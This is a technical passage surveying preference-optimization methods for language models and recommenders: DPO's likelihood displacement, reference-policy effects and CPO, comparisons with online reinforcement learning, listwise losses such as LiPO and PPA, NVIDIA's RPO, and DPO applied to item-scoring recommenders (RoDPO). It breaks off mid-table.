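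Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that an answer that wins every comparison can lose almost all its probability, although by that rule it should always gain. Each run used one prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-token answers. The table gives some of their results, showing the largest fall in the winning answer's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

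| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" in other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

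The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless despite its size, because the model switched to another way of writing "yes". The result in the third row is worse, because a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" became more likely to say "Yes".

One explanation lies in the last layer of a language model. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each possible token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If these two token vectors are similar, they largely cancel, and the difference may point in a direction quite unlike either of them.

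Suppose that "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1). If training moves the hidden vector by three times this difference, the score of "No" does not change, "Never" loses 3 points and "Yes" gains 3. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", they become 0.30, 0.001 and 0.70. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554, but the model now usually answers "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer "No".

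For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors. They add up the vectors along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each group at a different level of similarity. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the least similar group. Edit distance, which measures how much of the wording differs, did not predict these drops, so two answers can share few words and still cause the problem.

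The same researchers showed how this can undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each one write two answers per request, and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to make one of its refusals less likely. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

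This test was narrow, with a single behaviour to learn and mostly near-duplicate pairs. DPO does improve general instruction-following, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often harmless there. But anyone building a preference dataset has good reason to avoid pairing two answers of the same kind.

### Pairs that the reference policy has in the wrong order

DPO can also leave the preferred answer less likely than the rejected one, even if training works perfectly. Define a policy's log-probability margin as log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the policy favours the preferred answer. The earlier result about the best policy's log-odds then reads

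margin of π* = margin of π_ref + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

Suppose the reference margin is −3, so the rejected answer starts out about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. If the reward difference is 0.2, people choose the preferred answer 55% of the time under Bradley-Terry. With β = 0.1, the best policy's margin is −3 + 0.2/0.1 = −1, and the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. The preferred answer would become more likely only if the reward difference exceeded 0.3 or β were below 0.067.

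DPO reaches the same result as RLHF here. If 55 of 100 labelers choose y_w and 45 choose y_l, the DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preference is 0.55. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.2, which puts the policy's margin at −1. The implicit reward ranks the two answers correctly, but the policy still produces the worse one more often. This happens because the KL penalty penalizes large changes to the policy, and a 55% preference is too weak to justify one.

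Yang and colleagues build a stronger claim on this formula. The implicit assumption they see in DPO, that the best policy favours the preferred answer in every pair, requires

margin of π_ref > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

for all the data. According to their main theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if this condition holds. Where it fails, a policy can lower the DPO loss and yet favour the rejected answer, as long as its margin lies between the reference margin and zero. They call this region the undesirable solution space, and the policy in the example, at −1, is in it.

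The region exists, but the proof does not establish the "only if" in the theorem. To show that DPO and RLHF diverge, Yang and colleagues raise the policy's margin above the RLHF optimum and find that the DPO loss falls. However, they count the pair in only one order, as if nobody ever chose y_l. With such labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, even when the reference policy meets the condition. The other half of the proof uses labels that follow Bradley-Terry, so some people do choose y_l, and the loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum whether or not the condition holds.

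DPO and RLHF therefore differ because of one-sided labels, the problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described in 2024, rather than because of the reference policy. The difference matters in practice because many datasets contain each pair only once.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the gradient can become too weak to move a policy out of the undesirable region. This problem is worse when the reference margin is more negative. With β at 0.1 and a reference margin of −3, the weight on the pair drops only from 0.50 to 0.43 by the time the policy's margin reaches zero. With a reference margin of −47, it drops to 0.009.

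Margins of that size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues report that reference margins have a standard deviation of 46.69 and that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition at β = 0.1. However, a very negative margin may only mean that the preferred answer is longer, because each extra token usually lowers an answer's probability. Fifty extra tokens with a probability of 0.4 each lower the log-probability by about 46. The reward differences are also suspiciously small. Divided by β, they average 0.20, which implies an average difference of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, that would mean people choose the preferred answer only 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

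As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO). They add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy directly for a larger log-probability margin, with a constant γ (gamma) to set its strength. After an approximation, this leads to the DPO loss with an extra hurdle:

−log σ( implicit reward margin − γ · [ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

The hurdle is higher for pairs that the reference policy considers improbable. With γ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments, and the probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04 from the worked example, the hurdle is 0.25 × (50 + 25) = 18.75. At β = 0.1, the difference in log-ratios would have to reach 187.5 for the predicted preference to reach one half. Whole answers of several hundred tokens have far smaller probabilities, so the formula needs rescaling to be usable, but the published algorithm lists no such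 step. With a hurdle that high, the gradient weight would stay close to 1, and the loss would resemble the unweighted objective that made Rafailov and colleagues' summaries degenerate.

CPO nevertheless had higher reported win rates than DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and their 90% confidence intervals do not quite overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, the win rates corrected for answer length were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO.

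A bad reference policy hurts DPO in practice, whatever the status of the theorem. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as the reference policy and starting point for training on the rest. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. CPO also did worse than the 34.0% it scored with the original reference policy and the same judge.

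### DPO against online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning has a safeguard against displacement. If a policy starts to produce "Yes" where it should produce "No", the reward model or answer checker will give the sampled "Yes" answers low scores, and the next update will make them less likely. DPO cannot make this correction with a fixed dataset. Online methods should therefore do better if the scores are reliable.

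Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the methods under the same conditions in about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 models. The online method was a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy wrote four answers to each problem, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average, so the method needed no critic. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and the preference pairs for DPO came from the model's own answers to them. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format.

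| Parameters | Before training | SFT | DPO | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | not run |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | not run |

In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the online method beat DPO by 8.9 points, and simply training on correct solutions also beat DPO. The online method's advantage did not extend beyond the training task. The online and DPO models scored 26.6% and 26.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and averaged 59.5% and 59.2% on three general reasoning tests.

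Part of the GSM8K gap probably comes from answer formatting rather than mathematical ability. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict rule but 62.9% when the scoring program accepted answers in any form. Li also did no online training above 1.5 billion parameters, and the ranking of the other methods changed with model size. DPO trailed SFT at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but led it by more than 7 points at 7 billion. The study is good evidence that online training can outperform the other methods on a task with checkable answers, but it provides little evidence about large models.

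Li also compared the original DPO loss with 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs of each. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, was significantly worse. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO performed best. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point, but the data don't support such a precise estimate. The best alternative scored 4.1 points above DPO and still didn't reach the corrected significance threshold, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of that size. All the alternatives also ran with their published default settings, which may not have suited the task.

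Two smaller projects found DPO more useful than GRPO. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes plans for an agent that follows instructions. The agent's success rate was 0.21 when the planner was trained with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO. The paper attributes the difference to the task, which amounts to choosing the best of several plans. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to specialize a language model in statistics, dropped GRPO as unstable and complex. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO reached 57.9% on GSM8K, while two GRPO runs reached 55.4% and 57.2%. These differences are small, and a team that gets poor results from GRPO may have tuned it badly. But they do reflect a practical advantage of DPO, which has fewer parts that can go wrong.

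### DPO in open training recipes

According to Lambert, open research groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when DPO appeared in May 2023, and it took until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. The models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of research on it.

By late 2025, DPO was typically one of several training stages. Lambert describes how Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, used DPO on reasoning traces (the worked steps a model writes before its final answer) after supervised fine-tuning. The preference pairs followed an approach called delta learning, in which the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. For example, the chosen answer can come from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion. No labeler has to compare the two, because the larger model's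 answer is assumed to be better. Such pairs may also be less prone to displacement than two answers from the same model, if the difference in quality makes the answers' internal representations less similar.

Some other open recipes of the time combined DPO with other methods. Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-normalized version of DPO, then a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a second offline loss, on data that a reward model had scored.

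Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He considers DPO most useful in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data come from many different teacher models. He also thinks the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

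## LiPO: ranking several answers at once

DPO learns from two answers at a time, but preference data often come in longer lists. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine answers per prompt, since judging one more answer took little extra work once they had read the prompt. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues at Google, 2024) treats training on such lists as learning to rank, the branch of machine learning behind web search. A search engine scores documents for a query, and its training loss compares the resulting order with the correct one. In LiPO (listwise preference optimization), the prompt replaces the query and the answers replace the documents. Each answer's score, s_i, is its implicit reward from DPO.

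Each answer also has a label ψ_i between 0 and 1 for its quality. Any loss that compares labels with scores can then train the policy.

### DPO as a list of two

One of the oldest ranking losses is the pairwise logistic loss, which adds up a term for every pair in which answer i has a higher label than answer j:

Σ log( 1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)) ).

A list of two answers has only one such pair. Since log(1 + e^(−z)) equals −log σ(z), the sum reduces to −log σ(s_w − s_l), which is the DPO loss. A list of eight answers without ties has 28 pairs, and the logistic loss applies the DPO loss to each with equal weight.

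Other alignment methods correspond to other ranking losses. SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)), which stops pushing a pair apart once the margin reaches 1. PRO and a listwise version of DPO both maximize the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking.

All of these losses use the order of the labels but ignore their values. To show the problem, Liu and colleagues give two lists of three answers that the losses treat alike. In the first, the labels are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, so the best answer is excellent and the worst is terrible. In the second, they are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so the answers are nearly equal in quality.

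### The LiPO-λ loss

To use the label values, Liu and colleagues borrowed a method called LambdaLoss from web search. Their loss, LiPO-λ, multiplies each term of the logistic loss by a weight:

L = average over prompts of Σ Δ_ij · log( 1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)) ), summed over pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j,

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · | 1/D(τ(i)) − 1/D(τ(j)) |.

The gain G_i = 2^(ψ_i) − 1 grows with the label. The rank τ(i) is the answer's current position by the policy's scores, with 1 for the highest, and D(τ) = log(1 + τ) is the rank discount. The weight is how much the discounted cumulative gain, the unnormalized form of NDCG, would change if the two answers swapped places. The ranks depend on the policy's scores for the whole list, so the weights change during training.

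For example, if three answers A, B and C have labels 1, 0.5 and 0, their gains are 1, 0.414 and 0. With base-2 logarithms, the values of 1/D for ranks 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.631 and 0.5. The choice of base only rescales all the weights.

| Policy's current order | Weight of A against B | Weight of A against C | Weight of B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.054 |
| B, A, C (top two swapped) | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.207 |
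| A, C, B (bottom two swapped) | 0.293 | 0.369 | 0.054 |

When the policy swaps the top two answers, the misordered pair has a weight of 0.586 × 0.369 = 0.216. When it swaps the bottom two, the misordered pair has a weight of 0.414 × 0.131 = 0.054, a quarter as much. Most of the difference comes from the discount, which falls 2.8 times as much between ranks 1 and 2 as between ranks 2 and 3. The rest comes from the gain, which rises faster at high labels.

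If the policy ranks both lists from the earlier example correctly, the top pair's weight is about 58 times as large in the list with labels 0.99 and 0.50 as in the list with labels 0.51 and 0.50.

### The experiments

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, then sampled eight answers per prompt from the model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair of answers, and each answer's label was its average probability of winning. All the losses used the same lists, with β = 0.05. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat the reference text in the dataset, as judged by the reward model and by PaLM 2, a separate Google language model.

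| Loss | Summaries, reward model (%) | Summaries, PaLM 2 (%) | Dialogue, reward model (%) | Dialogue, PaLM 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO on all pairs) | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce (listwise DPO, PRO) | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

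PaLM 2's judgments are better evidence than the reward model's scores, because the reward model had also labelled the training data. LiPO-λ clearly beat DPO in dialogue when PaLM 2 was the judge, but it led by 1.2 points on summaries, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. A listwise loss did not by itself improve on DPO, since the Plackett-Luce loss did no better and the softmax loss did much worse.

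Human raters compared the outputs of DPO, the Plackett-Luce loss and LiPO-λ side by side. For summaries, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, DPO 19% and Plackett-Luce 16%, with no majority preference in the remaining cases. For dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ 27% of the time and the other two 20% each. The advantage over DPO on summaries nearly vanished when the policy had 11 billion parameters, with raters choosing LiPO-λ 27% of the time and DPO 25%.

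Most of the losses did better with longer lists than with lists of two, but only LiPO-λ improved consistently as lists grew. Replacing either the gain difference or the discount difference in LiPO-λ's weights with a constant made the results worse.

The researchers also tried OpenAssistant, a dataset where people had ranked three answers to each prompt. Because the data contained only ranks, every list got the same labels (0.83, 0.50 and 0.17), and the weights could reflect position but not how much better one answer was than another. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, and DPO won 25.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the gap amounts to two or three prompts.

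### Training on NDCG itself

LiPO-λ uses NDCG only to set its weights. NDCG cannot serve directly as a loss for gradient descent because it depends on ranks. A small change in a score usually leaves every rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) replaced the ranks with a smooth approximation in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*. Their method, PPA, computes a table of weights for how strongly each answer belongs at each rank. It uses these weights to average the gains at each rank, applies the usual discounts and maximizes the result. A temperature controls how closely the approximation follows true NDCG.

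With two answers and a temperature of 1, the weight of the better answer at rank 1 is σ(s_w − s_l). Apart from constants, the loss is then

−(G_w − G_l) · ( 1/D(1) − 1/D(2) ) · σ(s_w − s_l).

The first two factors are the LiPO-λ weight. PPA differs in using σ where LiPO-λ and DPO use log σ. If a pair is in the wrong order by 2 points, the derivative of log σ is 0.88, while that of σ is only 0.10. With PPA, the policy therefore learns little from pairs it has badly wrong. This may help when the label is mistaken, but it slows learning when the label is right.

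Zhao and colleagues built lists of eight answers for UltraFeedback prompts, labeled them with a reward model, and measured win rates against the fine-tuned starting model. For a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the average win rate over four tests was 60.2% with PPA, 58.8% with LambdaRank (their name for the LiPO-λ loss) and 58.7% with DPO on all pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates on AlpacaEval were 61.3%, 60.4% and 59.6%, in the same order. Human raters preferred PPA to LiPO-λ 54% of the time, but the 300 comparisons were spread over three match-ups, so this result is compatible with no difference.

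An earlier version of the work, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, includes a test with Mistral-7B in which the two ranking losses almost tied:

| Training signal from eight answers | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 67.4 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 79.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 78.3 |
| LambdaRank | 80.7 |
| Smoothed NDCG | 80.9 |

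These results support LiPO's claim that lists contain useful information, but they give less support to its weights. LambdaRank beat unweighted DPO on all pairs by 2.4 points with Mistral and by almost nothing with Qwen2, where the unweighted hinge loss did better than either. PPA's advantage also doesn't seem to come from NDCG itself. When the researchers lowered the temperature to follow true NDCG more closely, performance tended to decline. They suggest this happens because the gradients become zero or erratic, and because strictly ranking several good answers can make some of them less likely.

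Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, report a bigger improvement over LiPO, but they changed the score as well as the loss. Their score drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token, plus a margin that depends on rank. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen one 42.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for LiPO. When they used DPO's implicit reward as the score, their NDCG loss reached 38.3%, within the error margin of LiPO's result. With a reward model as the judge, those two methods had win rates of 53.9% and 53.7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the new score.

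Ties are another difficulty for ranking losses. If a program checks eight solutions to a math problem, several may be correct, and there is no reason to rank one correct solution above another. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) proposes GraphDPO, which groups tied answers and contrasts each answer only with those in worse groups. The paper reports better results than pairwise and listwise methods on mathematics and programming. Its criticism that listwise methods require a strict order applies to the Plackett-Luce loss but hardly to LiPO-λ, which skips pairs with equal labels.

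*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) also reports gains from ranked data, using two statistical models of choice with Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

### NVIDIA's comparison

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA found much less benefit from longer lists. They used the same large reward model to label the training answers and to judge the results, so that the scores would measure how well each loss optimized its intended target. They started from fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users.

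Their own family of losses, RPO, trains the implicit rewards to match the reward model's scores r_i, including how far apart these are. The version called RPO-bwd turns both sets of numbers into probabilities over the K answers and minimizes the divergence between them:

Σ p_i · log( p_i / q_i ), with p_i proportional to exp(η · r_i) and q_i proportional to exp(s_i),

where η (eta) sets the scale of the rewards. A second version, RPO-sqloo, minimizes squared differences instead. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on new prompts from the same source.

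| Loss | Answers per prompt | 8 billion parameters (%) | 70 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| RPO-bwd | 2 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO-bwd | 4 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| RPO-sqloo | 2 | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO-sqloo | 4 | 60.1 | 76.1 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that DPO, SimPO and RPO-bwd perform similarly when well tuned. RPO-sqloo did worse, so the choice of loss still makes some difference. Using four answers instead of two brought no significant improvement overall. The 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs, so differences of a few points there may be noise.

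### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less on the choice of loss than they seem to. LiPO-λ beat DPO on the same lists by 1 to 3 points in the main LiPO experiments. The 95% intervals for DPO in NVIDIA's smaller model extend 1 to 2 points either way, so NVIDIA's test could easily have missed an effect of that size. NVIDIA also did not test LiPO-λ. RPO-bwd belongs to the softmax family and has no rank weights, and Liu and colleagues had already found that a listwise loss may gain nothing from its extra information.

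The results on list size are harder to reconcile, because in the Mistral test DPO gained 12 points when it used all the rejected answers instead of only the worst. The difference probably comes from how each team chose its pairs. Zhao and colleagues paired the best of eight answers with the worst, which is an easy contrast and teaches the policy little about telling good answers from mediocre ones. Sun and colleagues paired the best of several samples with a random other one. Over 120,000 prompts, random choice supplies rejected answers of every quality, much like the "best against each of the others" setting that scored 79.2% with Mistral. NVIDIA's two-answer runs had also already used a longer list to select the preferred answer, so adding two more answers to the loss may have contributed little.

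The studies also used lists of different lengths. NVIDIA used at most four answers, while PPA beat the other methods only with lists longer than four. Model size may matter too, because LiPO-λ's lead with human raters shrank in the larger policy, but size cannot explain the large effect in Mistral-7B.

In NVIDIA's experiments, generating new answers during training made more difference than lengthening the list. With four answers per prompt, online RPO-bwd raised the win rate from 70.2% to 78.6% in the smaller model and from 77.1% to 85.7% in the larger one. In these runs, the judge itself scored the new answers. When the researchers replaced it with a reward model trained on the preference data, the online win rates fell to 57.3% and 52.9%, well below those of ordinary DPO on fixed pairs.

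## RoDPO: the DPO loss in a recommender that scores items

Most recommenders score items instead of writing text. RoDPO (robust direct preference optimization) applies the DPO loss to such a model. The loss there is almost the same as the Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) loss from 2009, so any benefit specific to DPO has to come from the small difference between the two.

### Bayesian Personalized Ranking

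A recommender can learn from purchase records by labelling every purchased item 1 and every other item 0, then fitting a model to the labels. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012, the online edition of a 2009 conference paper) points out that the items labelled 0 are the ones the model will later have to rank. A model that fit the labels perfectly would score all of them 0 and could not rank them. Such models work only because a penalty on large weights prevents a perfect fit.

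BPR trains on pairs of items instead. If user u has bought item i but not item j, it assumes that u prefers i to j. It doesn't pair two items the user has bought, or two the user hasn't, so the training data contain no information about the order of the items still to be ranked.

The loss comes from Bayes' rule. Let Θ stand for the model's weights and >_u for the user's true ranking. The most probable weights maximize

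p(Θ | >_u) ∝ p(>_u | Θ) · p(Θ).

Rendle and colleagues assume that users act independently and that a user's ordering of one pair is independent of every other pair, so the first factor becomes a product over pairs. Each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, with probability σ(s_i − s_j), where s_i is the model's score for item i and this user. For the second factor they assume that the weights are normally distributed around zero. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

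L = −Σ log σ(s_i − s_j) + λ‖Θ‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The independence assumption cannot be literally true, since someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. A single purchase also produces thousands of pairs. One of the paper's datasets, from an online shop, has 10,000 users, 4,000 items and 426,612 purchases, which yield roughly 1.7 billion pairs. The training program draws pairs at random and usually stops long before it has used them all.

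A second argument for the loss needs no probability model. A pair in the wrong order always has a loss of at least log 2, so the average loss per pair, divided by log 2, is an upper limit on the share of pairs in the wrong order. One minus that share is the AUC, the measure that Rendle and colleagues used in their tests. The proof of the limit is an exercise in *Personalized Ranking for Recommender Systems*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. On a sample of Netflix data, a BPR-trained model with 8 numbers per user and per film ranked about as well as a model with 128 trained with the weighted squared-error loss that Hu and colleagues had used for television shows.

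### DPO on item scores

To apply DPO, we need a probability for each item. A softmax turns the scores after history x into a policy:

π(i|x) = e^(s(x, i)) / Σ_j e^(s(x, j)).

Its logarithm is s(x, i) minus the logarithm of the sum. The sum is the same for every item, so it cancels when we subtract the log-probability of the rejected item from that of the chosen one:

log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = s_w − s_l.

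The same holds for the reference policy, and the DPO loss becomes

−log σ( β · [ (s_w − s_l) − (s_w,ref − s_l,ref) ] ).

If β = 1 and the reference model scores the two items equally, the loss is −log σ(s_w − s_l), which is BPR without the weight penalty. A reference policy that is uniform over the catalogue gives the two items in every pair equal scores. For this reason, *Preference Diffusion for Recommendation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes BPR on log-probabilities as a special case of DPO. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) instead treats DPO as a special pattern of BPR. Both descriptions are correct, because using the implicit reward, β · (s − s_ref), as the score in BPR gives DPO.

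The original motive for DPO is weaker here because the partition function Z(x) is easy to compute. It is intractable in a language model, but in a recommender with 12,000 items it is a sum of only 12,000 terms. If the reward r were known, no training would be necessary in principle, because the best policy has the scores s_ref + r/β, up to a constant for each user. But the reward is unknown, so the pairs are still needed to estimate it.

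### What the reference adds and what it costs

Suppose the model currently scores the chosen item 2.0 and the rejected item 1.0. The BPR loss depends only on the gap between these scores and equals −log σ(1.0) = 0.313. The DPO loss also subtracts the reference model's gap. If the reference model scored the items 1.5 and 1.2, its gap is 0.3, so with β = 1 the DPO loss is −log σ(1.0 − 0.3) = 0.403. The table adds two other reference models. Its last column is the gradient weight, which sets how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart.

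| Reference scores (chosen, rejected) | Margin in the DPO loss | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 (same as BPR) | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| 1.2 and 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.241 | 0.214 |

With a reference, the model learns a correction to existing scores. This can help when the pairs are few or noisy, because the correction builds on what the earlier model learned from the full purchase history. BPR's weight penalty, by contrast, pulls the model's weights towards zero, where they encode no information about the users.

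However, the recommender shows items in order of s, and DPO can leave a pair in the wrong order, as it can in language models. Suppose the reference scored the chosen item 1.0 and the rejected one 3.0, and training has moved these scores to 1.5 and 2.5. The DPO loss is down to 0.313, while the BPR loss is 1.313. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that most pairs are in the right order.

Purchase data also weaken the theoretical case for a reference, because the chosen item wins every comparison after a given history. When one option always wins, β has no effect on the best policy, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed for language models. In practice the reference still matters, because training stops early and users with similar histories buy different things, which pulls the shared weights in different directions.

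The reference model takes up memory and needs its own pass over each user's history. If the rejected items change during training, computing the reference scores in advance would mean storing a score for every item in the catalogue for each training example. A frozen model also goes out of date, and it has no trained score for items added to the catalogue after it was frozen. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls a fixed reference unsuitable for end-to-end online learning, in which a recommender keeps training as new data arrive.

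### When the rejected item is one the user would have liked

*Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RoDPO, which is designed to cope with false negatives. One of the paper's examples shows how hard these are to recognize. A user has bought a toy called Cyber Hoop and then an Iron Man figure. An earlier recommender suggests a Spider-Man figure, while RoDPO suggests a flying toy called Sky Gliderz, which the user buys next. Huang and colleagues treat Spider-Man as a hard negative that RoDPO correctly ranked lower. But someone who has just bought Iron Man may well like Spider-Man too and may never have seen that figure in the shop, so it could be a false negative.

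According to the paper, this difficulty sets recommendation apart from language models, where rejected answers are strictly undesirable. This claim is too strong, since labelers often disagree about which answer is better.

Under a pairwise loss, a false negative does the most damage when the model already scores it high. If the rejected item scores 2 points higher than the chosen one, BPR gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.88, while DPO, starting from the same model, gives it 0.5. The reference model therefore reduces the initial gradient weight for a high-scoring rejected item, whether or not that item is a false negative.

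It is unclear from experiments with BPR whether hard negatives are worth the risk. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* compares random negatives with hard ones, each the highest-scoring of ten random candidates. With a simple BPR model, hard negatives lowered NDCG@10 (NDCG computed over the top ten places) from 0.264 to 0.250 on a small film dataset, but raised it from 0.056 to 0.069 on Yelp, the largest and sparsest dataset in the comparison. These negatives are only mildly hard, since the highest-scoring of ten random candidates from a catalogue of 19,921 businesses has an average rank of about 1,800.

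The same paper proposes to estimate which items a user has probably seen. It groups users with similar tastes and draws negatives that are popular within the user's group. With LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of users and items, this raised NDCG@10 on the small film dataset from 0.288 with hard negatives to 0.332. *Enhanced Bayesian Personalized Ranking for Robust Hard Negative Sampling in Recommender Systems* (2024) keeps the hard negatives but changes the BPR loss to limit the damage from false negatives.

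### How RoDPO trains

RoDPO keeps the DPO loss as it is and changes only how the program picks the rejected item. Training has two stages.

1. Train the recommender for 15 epochs (passes through the data) with cross-entropy, −log π(y_w|x), which raises the probability of the item the user chose next. Then freeze a copy as the reference.
2. For each training example, score the whole catalogue and take the 50 highest-scoring items, leaving out the chosen one. Draw one of the 50 at random, with equal probability, as the rejected item.
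3. Adjust the weights to reduce the combined loss, L = cross-entropy + λ · DPO, with β = 1. Here λ is the weight of the DPO term; the paper does not report its value.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the second stage and repeat until training converges. The pool of 50 changes as the scores change.

Among the items other than y_w, cross-entropy already pushes hardest against those that the model rates highest, false negatives included. The derivative of −log π(y_w|x) with respect to another item's score is that item's probability, so an item with a probability of 0.02 gets a push twenty times as strong as one with 0.001. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' criticism that cross-entropy treats all the other items as equally negative.

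The effect of adding the DPO term depends on the sampling rule. If the model's highest-scoring unchosen item has a probability of 0.02, cross-entropy pushes its score down with a strength of 0.02 each time the example comes up. With λ = 1, the DPO term initially pushes with a strength of 0.5 against whichever item the program draws. The table shows the average effect on the top-scoring item in a catalogue of about 12,000.

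| Rule for the rejected item | Chance of drawing the top-scoring item | Average extra push |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 in 12,000 | 0.00004 |
| Highest-scoring | 1 | 0.5 |
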